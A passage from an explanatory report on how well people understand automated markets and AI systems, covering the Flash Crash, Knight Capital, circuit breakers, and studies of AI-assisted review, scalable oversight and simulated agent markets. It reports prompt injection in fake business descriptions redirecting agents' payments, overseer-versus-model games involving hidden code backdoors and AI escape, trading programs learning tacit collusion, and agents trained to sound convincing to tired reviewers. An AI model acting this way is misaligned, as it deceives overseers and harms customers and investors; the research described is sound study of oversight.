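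That study covered more than 15,000 accounts, but only their completed trades, so it could not show orders that were never filled. Such orders became central in April 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini. The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao used a program to place four to six very large sell orders slightly above the market price and to move them as the market moved, so that almost nobody could accept them. Other traders could see the orders and might conclude that prices were about to fall. Placing orders with the intent to cancel them is called spoofing.

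Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 and agreed to pay more than $38 million. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program changed its orders more than 81,000 times on the day of the crash, but only 81 contracts traded. At one point its orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the E-mini. Sarao cancelled them at 2:40, about a minute before the plunge. Regulators already had access to market records, but the law firm Hagens Berman says its whistleblower client helped them bring the case.

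Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. That does not prove that the crash depended on him, and a defendant settling a case has little reason to dispute how his orders affected the market. Aldrich and colleagues investigated his role by reconstructing the waiting orders to the millisecond. On the days they examined, imbalances at prices far from the market had little or no relationship with subsequent price changes. They judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash and found the official explanation consistent with the data. But they could not rule out that some trading programs monitored those distant orders and withdrew because of them.

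Their paper gives three reasons why nobody can settle the matter: the event cannot be rerun, outsiders do not have the trading programs that were active that day, and several possible causes were present at once. People disagreed even about a matter of record. Nanex, a data company, argued that none of the large seller's orders were placed to trade immediately, while two researchers with the seller's own records found that half were.

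AI could search millions of order messages for patterns like Sarao's much sooner than five years after the crash, but it could not recover a deleted trading program or a deleted log. A firm that saves each version of its AI agents, along with their inputs, could later replay its own decisions. Replaying the whole market would require every other firm's agents too, or a simulated market of AI traders.

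### A market swing without a single cause

On 15 October 2014 something similar happened in US Treasury securities, the government bonds that investors treat as the safest asset in the world. The yield on the ten-year bond moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points that day but closed only 0.06 points below its opening level, according to the law firm Proskauer's summary of the official findings. The sharpest fall and rebound took twelve minutes. There had been only three larger moves within a day since 1998, all caused by major policy announcements, according to Treasury & Risk's *Banks Called Out for Treasuries Volatility* (2015), but there was no such announcement this time.

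Five government bodies, including the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve, investigated with data that the public cannot see. Their report appeared almost nine months later and described what happened in much more detail than why. It found no "clear, single cause", but it reported that for six minutes banks made few or no offers to trade, and that high-frequency firms often took both sides of the same trade.

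Their answer may be correct, because an event can have several causes that mattered only in combination. Naming only one of them would make a report easier to remember but less accurate. However, supervisors cannot tell from this answer which change would prevent another crash.

### A simple fault that nobody found in time

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of US share trading. On 1 August 2012 its software made four million trades that nobody wanted, in 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to four ordinary decisions:

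- In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
- In 2005 engineers moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had completed an order, and did not retest the function.
- In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for turning on Power Peg.
- A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers.

When customer orders with that switch arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them properly. The eighth turned on Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept trading long after the orders were complete.

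Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but the system had not been set up to raise alarms, and nobody acted on the emails before the market opened at 9:30. Senior employees then saw huge positions building up in an account that also collected trades from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers then began to use Power Peg too.

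The staff could not explain what was happening or predict what their own repair would change. A language model might have helped, since it could have read all 97 emails in seconds and connected them with that week's installation. But someone would still have needed the authority to disconnect the system based on that guess, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

### How long the explanations took

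| Event | Duration | Time until the official account | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | 36 minutes | 147 days | A large sale and the reactions of fast traders |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | 441 days | Old code on one server |
| US Treasury market, 2014 | 12 minutes | 271 days | No single cause |

These delays are a crude measure. They include the time officials spent drafting and agreeing on the text, and in Knight's case negotiating a settlement, so the investigators may have understood the fault long before the SEC published its order. For the Flash Crash, 147 days is more likely too short. The CFTC added Sarao to its account of the causes in 2015, and academics were still disputing the role of fast traders seven years after the crash.

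In the table, the time needed for an explanation also seems to have little to do with how much trading was involved. The cause of Knight's four million trades can be stated in one sentence. Investigators had to examine only one firm's code, which they could run again. In the other two cases, the cause was the way many firms reacted to one another, and no one had all of their programs.

### Perrow's theory

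The sociologist Charles Perrow studied why complex systems fail catastrophically, as the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did in 1979. He classified systems by two properties. Interactive complexity means parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators struggle to understand at the time. Tight coupling means a failure spreads too quickly for easy recovery. In Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, Chris Clearfield and James Owen Weatherall argue that modern markets have both. Trading firms' secret programs interact with exchanges and data suppliers, and the firms rely on similar models and automatic stops.

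The Flash Crash fits this description quite well. The selling program reacted to trading it had set off, and within minutes other traders carried the fall from futures to shares. The Treasury event also seems interactively complex, since five government bodies could not isolate a cause. Yet both markets recovered in less than an hour, whereas under Perrow's theory a tightly coupled system should be hard to rescue. Unlike a melted reactor core, a market may be able to repair itself, because low prices attract buyers.

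Knight is the clearest case of tight coupling, since every minute of diagnosis cost another $10 million. Whether it was complex is more debatable. An engineer could explain the whole fault afterwards, but it arose from four decisions over nine years, none of which would have done harm alone. A system can evidently be simple in hindsight and still produce an interaction that its operators cannot work out as it happens.

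The theory's main weakness is that it gives no way to measure either property before something fails, and anyone can call a system complex after an accident. Clearfield and Weatherall also compare the market to a pile of sand, where an added grain usually stays where it lands but occasionally starts an avalanche. On this view it makes no sense to ask whether Waddell & Reed or Sarao caused the crash, because the market was ready to collapse and many things could have set it off. That would explain why ordinary sales usually pass without incident. But they do not say how to recognise a market that is ready to collapse, so the idea is difficult to refute and supervisors cannot use it to predict anything.

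Coupling is more useful for choosing safeguards, because people can loosen it without first understanding the interactions. If an AI agent orders office chairs for delivery next week, a manager has several days to catch a mistake and cancel. If the agent buys shares, the manager has no such time unless someone builds in a delay.

### Recording every order

The Flash Crash also led regulators to seek better records. They had been combining separate data from exchanges and brokers, which was slow and prone to error. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that follows each order in US shares and listed options across all the exchanges, from creation to cancellation or completion. The SEC approved the plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported in July 2024 that they had fully implemented it, fourteen years after the crash. Accounting Today's *SEC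 reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* reports that it cost more than $500 million to build.

Trading grew faster than the audit trail's planners expected. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) says that the 2016 plan allowed for 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the system took in 154 trillion events, about 611 billion per trading day. Daily options quotes rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, roughly 50% a year.

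The SEC had expected the system to cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The cost per million records fell from $3.80 in the original plan to about $1.60 in that budget, but volume rose tenfold, so the total cost more than quadrupled. These figures provide a real example of the earlier models' comparison of growth rates, although they cover only the cost of storing and processing records, not the additional cost of understanding them.

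Regulators responded partly by collecting and keeping less. The consolidated audit trail's 2026 budget is about $156 million. In March 2026 the SEC approved shorter storage and less processing, which it expects to save $50–70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). In January it had let the exchanges remove customers' names and other personal details, so investigators must request the identity of whoever placed an order separately. Better Markets urged the SEC not to dismantle the system any further. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, criticises the system's cost overruns in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* and wants the SEC to run and fund it. The SEC has since proposed to take charge of the system, with comments due in January 2027,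 according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026).

The audit trail may not have shortened any of the three investigations by much. It covers neither futures, where the Flash Crash began, nor Treasury securities. It covers the shares Knight traded, but Knight's problem was in its own servers and emails. The trail would be most useful for tracing how the Flash Crash spread among individual shares. Nobody appears to have published a reconstruction of a comparable crash that used the completed database or relied on AI analysis, so there is no later delay to compare with the 147 days.

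### Safeguards that need no explanation

The five-second pause on 6 May 2010 came from a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading when prices move too far too fast. Many investors leave standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. The exchange's software checked whether a chain of these sales would move the E-mini by more than six index points, which required no information about who was selling or why. If the chain would move the price that far, the software stopped all trades for five seconds and then reopened trading with an auction. Traders could still add, change or cancel orders during the pause.

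Two weeks after the crash, before investigators had explained it, the SEC's chair said the agency was working with the exchanges to extend pauses to individual shares. A related safeguard, the price band, blocks trades outside a set range around the recent price, and would have prevented anyone from selling Accenture shares for a cent.

The E-mini stabilised as soon as the pause ended, which is the best-known evidence that circuit breakers work. Aldrich and colleagues point to another possible reason for the recovery. From about the time the crash began, public reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later, so some traders may have been looking at old prices. Shortly after the pause, once the delay had reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to mark these reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders might have returned because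 they had five seconds to think, because they could trust their data again, or for both reasons, and one episode is not enough to tell which.

A pause also protects only the market it applies to. Accenture and many other shares hit their lowest prices after the E-mini had begun to recover. Trading firms also have automatic stops that switch off their programs when prices look wrong. These make sense for each firm, but if many firms stop at once, there may be nobody left to buy. And a halt that investors can see coming may encourage them to sell before it arrives. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it closed the stock market early on two days. Critics blamed this kind of rush to sell, though share prices were also falling for other reasons.

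Knight shows that the limit has to be on the right quantity. The firm had a rule that prevented its software from trading at more than 9.5% above or below the best price available when an order arrived. The rule allowed millions of trades within that price band, and it didn't cover the 212 orders at all, because customers had sent them before the market opened. An enforced limit on the size of the firm's positions would have worked. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no software enforced it, and the positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at an even pace, they would have passed the limit within the first second.

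An SEC rule had required brokers to have automatic limits of this kind since July 2011. Knight's compliance staff concluded that the firm met the rule, but they had mostly listed its controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. A safeguard can work even if nobody understands the next failure, but someone has to verify that it is connected to the system it is supposed to stop. This check is limited in scope, and firms could apply it to AI agents by trying to exceed the agents' spending limits in a test.

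### What famous failures leave out

People study these three events because they went badly wrong, so they reveal little about how often automated markets fail. Clearfield and Weatherall note that a firm like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble. Aldrich and colleagues compared the Flash Crash with 9 August 2011, when the Chicago exchange handled more order messages than on any previous day. Markets were under similar stress, and prices followed a very similar path for most of the same afternoon hour, but there was no crash.

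But days without a crash are weak evidence of comprehension. Nobody wrote a report explaining why the market held up on 9 August 2011, and traders that day may have understood it no better than those active on 6 May 2010. Researchers could learn more by sampling stressful days, most of which passed without a crash, and asking supervisors or their AI tools to predict which came close to one. A tool that could pick out 6 May from the morning's data, without also flagging 9 August, would be better evidence of understanding than another account of what went wrong.

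## Experiments on AI-assisted review and on markets of AI agents

Researchers can measure how much AI helps reviewers by planting an error in a document and counting how many of them find it. They can also build a small market of AI agents, which produces the kind of behaviour that an overseer of such agents might have to explain. They can't rerun the Flash Crash, but they can run a simulated market many times, changing one condition at a time.

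### Reviewers with and without AI help

If a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, a court can rule for the plaintiff by default, but someone must first check that the claim meets a list of requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who did this check alone with people who had an AI tool that supplied citations. Over 204 paired comparisons, average accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with the tool, and the time spent on each requirement was more than 25% lower. The accuracy gain was a 6.0% relative improvement, which implies that the error rate fell from roughly 12% to 6%.

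The tool reduced both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Correct rejections rose by 33 percentage points for one category of major error, and correct acceptances rose by 13 points for one category of minor error. Precision generally improved, meaning that a larger share of the reviewers' positive findings were right, with no sign that they missed more as a result.

This is good evidence that AI can make review faster and more accurate. But the task suits AI well, because the requirements are known in advance. The time saving is also modest if it happens only once. A court that needs 25% less time per case can handle a third more cases, and a caseload growing at 30% a year would fill that extra capacity in about 13 months.

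Two experiments on code review measured speed and got opposite results. In *DeputyDev* (2025), the team that built an AI review assistant tested it in a controlled experiment with more than 200 engineers. Reviews took 23% less time per proposed change and 40% less per line of code, according to *Intuition to Evidence* (2025). These figures don't show whether engineers understood the code sooner or read it less carefully. To find out, the team would have had to count the defects that got past review.

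*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes the other experiment, a randomised trial on live software in late 2024. When a reviewer commented on a colleague's code, an AI tool suggested a repair. Reviewers who saw these suggestions spent 5.5% longer looking at the code. The total time for reviewing and fixing rose by 3.0%, which could have been chance. The slowdown disappeared when the tool showed its suggestions to the code's author and kept them collapsed for the reviewer. The suggestions, which were meant to save the author work, had given the reviewer more to read. It is unclear whether the extra reading was wasted, since a reviewer who checks an AI repair may catch a bad one.

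Neither result shows whether teams keep up over time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found no correlation between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up, but overloaded teams may be quicker to adopt AI, which could hide a benefit.

### Errors that reviewers do not look for

Some defects produce no error message, so a reviewer finds them only by testing the right case. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants asked a coding agent to write programs and then decided whether the results were acceptable. One program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, treating approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 should leave a balance of zero, so testing that pair would have exposed the fault.

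In 23 of 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to "check" its work without saying what to examine. They had an AI tool throughout that could have run any test they proposed. But they lacked an idea of what might be wrong, which is closer to a problem of comprehension than of review capacity.

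A better display may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Reaching the same accuracy in less time increases review capacity, but the extra confidence is a risk because people who feel surer may ask for fewer second opinions.

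One test of AI-assisted comprehension, suggested in the first section, is whether a person can notice when the tool is wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) ran this kind of test with experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. Given one wrong and one correct rating, the experts agreed less with the wrong one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They detected 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, which were the largest.

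Teaching quality is a matter of judgement, so experts who accepted a wrong AI rating may sometimes have had a defensible reason. An auditor comparing an invoice with an order should catch more errors. The experts also rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, so a wrong rating they missed did not necessarily mislead them.

People can contribute usefully even if they catch few errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed one person and a team of AI agents through three X-ray experiments. The person caught 12% of the agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26% in the third. Agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, whereas the person often noticed results that made no scientific sense, particularly when an agent had plotted them. The person also made mistakes, such as saying the team had collected no data when the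 files were already on disk. The study had no comparison team without AI, and its counts leave out errors that nobody noticed.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research of this kind uses artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. A participant who spends an hour looking for planted errors is probably more alert than an employee who has been approving the same agent's work for a year.

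### Whether overseeing AI erodes the skills it requires

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged use of AI weakens the abilities this employee needs for oversight, including critical thinking, vigilance and knowledge of the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this idea in 1983 as an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails.

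Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could make oversight even harder. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train the next version on it. Tired users approve plans that merely sound convincing, so this training could produce agents that are better at sounding convincing.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's research, some of which bears more directly on the claim than the rest. The closest to a physical measurement is a study of brain activity, which found reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence. The participants were writing rather than checking, and lower activity during an assisted task might only mean that the task was easier.

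They also cite studies in which people accepted wrong suggestions, or took fluent prose or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. These studies show that people rely on AI too much, but people can do so on their first day of using it, without having lost any skill. Other sources, some of them on older kinds of automation, describe lost skill and reduced vigilance after long use. The evidence about coding agents comes partly from developers' own accounts. One developer called the work "stultifying", and another described babysitting the outputs. Such accounts are a good reason to investigate, but people are poor judges of whether their own ability has declined.

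The experiment on default judgments points the other way, since people reviewed better with AI than without it. The tool's citations may have helped them check its answers instead of leading them to agree without checking. But the experiment compared people who had the tool with people who did not, so it did not test how well regular users would do if they lost it.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that following an agent's plan while the agent carries it out is harder than evaluating a search result, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. This is a plausible reason to think that oversight is getting harder, but it doesn't show that overseers are getting worse.

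An experiment could separate the two by randomly assigning reviewers to work with or without AI for six months, then having them all look for the same planted errors without AI. Some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, including planted errors and regular practice without AI, would also produce much of the necessary data.

Which skills decline also matters. An auditor loses little by forgetting how to add up a ledger by hand, because software does it reliably, but one who can no longer tell that a set of accounts looks wrong cannot notice when the AI tool fails.

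### Overseers weaker than the systems they watch

AI tools could help less as the systems under review become more capable than the tools. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with language models on both sides and no people. One model acted as the overseer and another tried to defeat it, in four games. They measured each model's general ability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that uses the same Elo scale as chess. On that scale, a player who is 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. With the overseer 400 points behind, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates:

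| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The figures come from trend lines fitted to the games' results and allow for a chain of intermediate overseers wherever that would help.

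The slopes of those trend lines are more informative than the success rates for comparing growth rates. In debate, Mafia and wargames, a given rise in general ability improved the overseer's play more than the opponent's. If both sides' general ability rose equally, overseers would win more often in those three games but less often in backdoor code, the closest of the four to auditing. In backdoor code, however, stronger models were only more likely to write backdoors that worked, and did not hide them any better.

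The games are much simpler than real oversight. The backdoors were in short programs and were often obvious to people, and the models misbehaved because the researchers had told them to. Overseers of newer models may also have less to read, since models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

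### A marketplace of buying and selling agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents buy from other AI agents. Each customer's agent receives a request, such as a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The agent searches a directory, asks businesses about prices and amenities, receives offers and pays for one. In the larger version, 100 customers dealt with 300 businesses. The customers and businesses were all invented, so the researchers knew the best possible purchase in every case.

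Each purchase's score was its value to the customer minus its price. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If the items cost $20 on average, an agent that met every requirement for $18 earned its customer $22. An agent that paid $18 at a restaurant without the required live music lost its customer $18.

The best models came very close to the ideal outcome when the directory returned the three best-matching businesses, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

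One reason may be that agents tended to accept the first offer. They chose it 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell. Taking the first offer does no harm if later ones are no better, so the falling benefit to customers is stronger evidence of a problem than the acceptance rates.

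Some agents were also easy to deceive. The researchers altered business descriptions to include invented awards, fabricated reviews or text posing as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, the fake instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. All of these models were released in 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date. The experiment still shows that a market's behaviour can change greatly when its participants switch models.

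What an outsider could have detected depends on which records they had. A tax authority that saw only who paid whom and how much could notice that one restaurant was suddenly receiving all the business, but it could not tell whether the restaurant had better food, faster replies or a fraudulent description.

The operator of the market could see far more, because every search, message, offer and payment passes through a central server. If each of 30 deals had three equally good offers, the first to arrive should win about ten, so an operator who counted 18 would have strong grounds to suspect a bias. But real offers are seldom equally good, and a business that replies quickly may be better in other ways too, so the operator would need to vary the order in which offers arrive. This is easy in a simulation and possible on a real platform.

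Even the operator needed to know what each customer had asked for in order to calculate whether customers were well served. These requests were on file in the experiment, but in a real market they might remain in a private conversation between a customer and an agent.

### Trading algorithms that learn not to compete

Someone who had the messages could explain any individual deal in the marketplace without much difficulty. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studied programs that send each other no messages. It simulated a financial market in which a few speculators know what an asset is worth. If every speculator trades heavily on that knowledge, the price soon reflects it and each earns little. If they all hold back, they earn more as a group, but each could then profit by trading a little more than the others.

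The speculators in the simulation are programs that use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of the estimated profit from every action in every situation. After each trade it adjusts the relevant entry, and it occasionally tries a different action. The only past information it uses as input is the asset's value and price in the previous period.

*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes AI trading programs that earned higher profits than competition would have allowed. This happened when other investors did either little random trading or a lot of it, but not when they did a moderate amount.

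When there is little random trading, a speculator who trades too aggressively visibly moves the price. The programs learn to trade lightly while the price stays near its expected level and heavily once it strays too far. The heavy trading cuts everyone's profits, so each program learns to avoid triggering it. Human cartels sometimes enforce their agreements in a similar way, but the programs do this without having made one.

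When there is a lot of random trading, the programs hold back because they learn badly. Suppose that bold trading earns either $10 or −$6 with equal chances, an average of $2, while cautious trading always earns $1. A program might correctly expect $2 from bold trading but then lose $6. If it gives the latest result half the weight, its estimate drops to −$2, so it switches to caution and rarely discovers its mistake. A $10 gain would have raised the estimate to $6, but a loss on the next trade would have brought it down to zero. Good luck therefore only delays the switch, and all the programs drift towards caution. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and it still earns the programs more than competition would.

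In both cases, trading becomes harder for other investors and prices carry less information about the asset's value. Dou and colleagues could measure this because they knew the asset's true value and could calculate the profits under perfect competition, whereas an outside observer would have only orders and prices.

An observer with records for each account could have seen the punishments, because several accounts would start trading heavily at once after a large price movement. But independent traders who react to the same news would do this too. Collusion through bad learning is even harder to detect because it involves no punishments. The observer would see traders who respond weakly to what they know, which looks like ordinary prudence. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, that the machines "come to behave in a way that is difficult to detect".

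A supervisor with copies of the programs could learn much more than one with only the trading records. It could run them in a simulation, force one to trade aggressively, and see whether the others retaliated. The supervisor would also need a new legal standard, because regulators investigating collusion usually look for communication or intent, and these programs would leave evidence of neither.

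Dou and colleagues present their study as a qualitative proof of concept. All of the programs used the same algorithm with identical settings, which makes collusion easier but isn't necessary for it. Agents built on language models might behave quite differently. Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because being in a laboratory doesn't change how a program behaves. Whether the result applies to real markets still depends on how closely the simulated market resembles a real one and on whether firms use programs like these. Goldstein acknowledges that no data is available on which traders use which algorithms.

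### Programs that plan a bubble

Dou and the same colleagues later made the programs able to anticipate how today's trades will affect tomorrow's market (*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, 2026). The simulation also included investors who buy because a price is rising and sell because it is falling. Traders who would normally correct a wrong price could do so only to a limited extent.

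Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $110. The planning programs buy together, the trend-followers join in, and the price reaches $120. The planning programs then sell to the trend-followers as the price returns to $110. They can do the reverse after bad news.

Such a scheme is hard to sustain even for people who can talk to each other. Once the price reaches $120, each member wants to sell before the rest. Before a bubble has formed, members have little to lose, so the threat of punishment is weak. When the market had enough trend-following, the programs overcame both problems without communicating, which made the market more fragile.

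An observer could see the price rise too far and fall back, and account records would show the same few traders buying on the way up and selling near the top. But when the price was $120, nobody outside the group would know the asset was worth $110. The prosecutors of Navinder Sarao could point to thousands of orders he never meant to fill, but here every trade would be genuine. An honest investor who bought early on good news and sold when the price seemed too high would leave much the same record. If the same accounts profited this way from dozens of price swings, the case against them would be much stronger, but by then the trend-followers would have lost money dozens of times.

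### An experiment in which both sides improve

Almost no experiment lets the activity being overseen and the overseer's tools improve together. Studies of reviewers usually change the tool and keep the material fixed, while the simulated markets contain no overseer. The agents in Magentic Marketplace did not learn from one purchase to the next, and Bansal and colleagues suggest repeated interaction as an extension. Engels and colleagues come closest. They tested many combinations of weak and strong models as overseer and overseen, but they kept the games the same and used no human overseers.

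Suppose an overseer has to predict how a market of AI agents will respond to a new rule. Researchers test two generations of the market and two generations of the overseer's tools, in every combination, and find these invented shares of correct predictions:

| | Older tools | Newer tools |
|---|---|---|
| Older market | 70% | 80% |
| Newer market | 50% | 60% |

An experiment that kept the market fixed would correctly find that the newer tools raise accuracy by ten percentage points. But an overseer who upgraded while the market also changed would have gone from 70% to 60% accuracy. Researchers can see that comprehension is falling despite better tools only if they test every combination of tools and markets.

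Such a test should measure all three parts of comprehension. To test explanation, researchers could plant a fault, such as a seller with a fraudulent description or a group of colluding agents, and record how long overseers take to find the cause. To test prediction, they could ask overseers to forecast the next week's prices and market shares. To test intervention, they could ask overseers what would happen if every agent's budget were halved, then halve the budgets and run the market many times to get a fairly exact answer, which nobody could obtain for a real economy.

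The overseers would need the same working hours and money in every round, because extra effort could otherwise hide a loss of comprehension. They should also examine markets with no planted fault, so that researchers can count false alarms. Some overseers would see only payments and others would also see messages, which would separate the effect of complexity from the effect of missing records. Some would use the same AI model as the traders and others a different one, to measure the effect of shared blind spots. A short test without AI in every round would show whether the overseers were losing skill, as Mitchell and colleagues predict.

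The agents should also be able to adapt to the overseer. Banks used the analytical software Intex to build more complicated products, and a seller's agent might similarly learn which tricks the overseer's tool misses. A test in which the agents can't adapt would probably be too favourable to the overseer.

Two generations are not enough to estimate a growth rate, but researchers could add more without waiting years because many older models are still available. They could build markets from the models of 2024, 2025 and 2026 and give overseers tools from the same years. Simulated agents are cheap to run repeatedly. Most of the expense would be the overseers' time, because each person could face a given fault only once and every combination of market and tools would therefore need a new group.

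## Software written by AI and what its maintainers understand

Some software companies now let AI write most of their code. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its AI, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each of its engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

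Other companies' figures are lower but still high. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved the code. It also cites a Sonar survey in which 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025, a broader category than Google's.

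Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is compatible with Anthropic's 90%, because an engineer can tell an agent what to build and send back its first two attempts without typing any code. The share of code that AI typed is therefore a poor measure of how much people understood.

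### Lines of code measure volume

An engineer who contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024 would contribute 4,500 a day at 45 times that rate. A reviewer reading 500 lines an hour would need nine hours to read them. But if most of those lines came from renaming a function that appears in 4,000 places, the reviewer could check them in a minute, because they all follow from one decision. A one-line change to a payment limit might warrant an afternoon of review.

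Lines of code are also a poor measure of value. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer was merging code at eight times the 2024 daily rate, but the median estimate in a poll of 130 research staff was about four times as much output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That estimate may still be too high, because people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools, which are now well out of date, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Anthropic may also have counted different things for its eight-times and 45-times figures, because the jump between them in one quarter is so steep.

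### What happens after the code is written

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that had not. Adopters wrote much more code at first, but the increase faded within a few months. Warnings from automated quality checks rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 41%, and these increases lasted. Larger codebases contain more of both, so this does not prove that each line became harder to understand. However, the researchers found that the added complexity contributed to the slowdown.

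Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but their reviews took 91% longer, their average change was 154% larger, and they had 9% more bugs per developer. These are correlations from a vendor, and heavy users may differ from other teams in many other ways. GitClear, another vendor, found that copied and pasted code rose from 8.3% of changed lines in 2021 to 12.3% in 2024. Duplicated code is a problem for maintainers, who may fix a fault in one copy without knowing that others exist.

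Hale (2026) also points to reviewers in a more recent report, *AI agents are great at writing new code*, calling review the next bottleneck. The controlled studies in the previous section found that AI could shorten or lengthen reviews, depending partly on how the tool presented its suggestions.

Hardly anyone has tested whether developers can explain code they approved. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, provides the nearest evidence. It had 52 developers complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library and take a quiz straight afterwards. Those who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not. Participants who asked the AI to explain things tended to do better than those who only had it write code. All of them were new to the library and used it for one short session, so the results may not apply to people who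 have maintained the same program for years.

### AI as a reader of old code

Companies often keep old software because replacing it is risky. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years. While one team writes the new version, others keep adding features to the old one, and the new version has to catch up.

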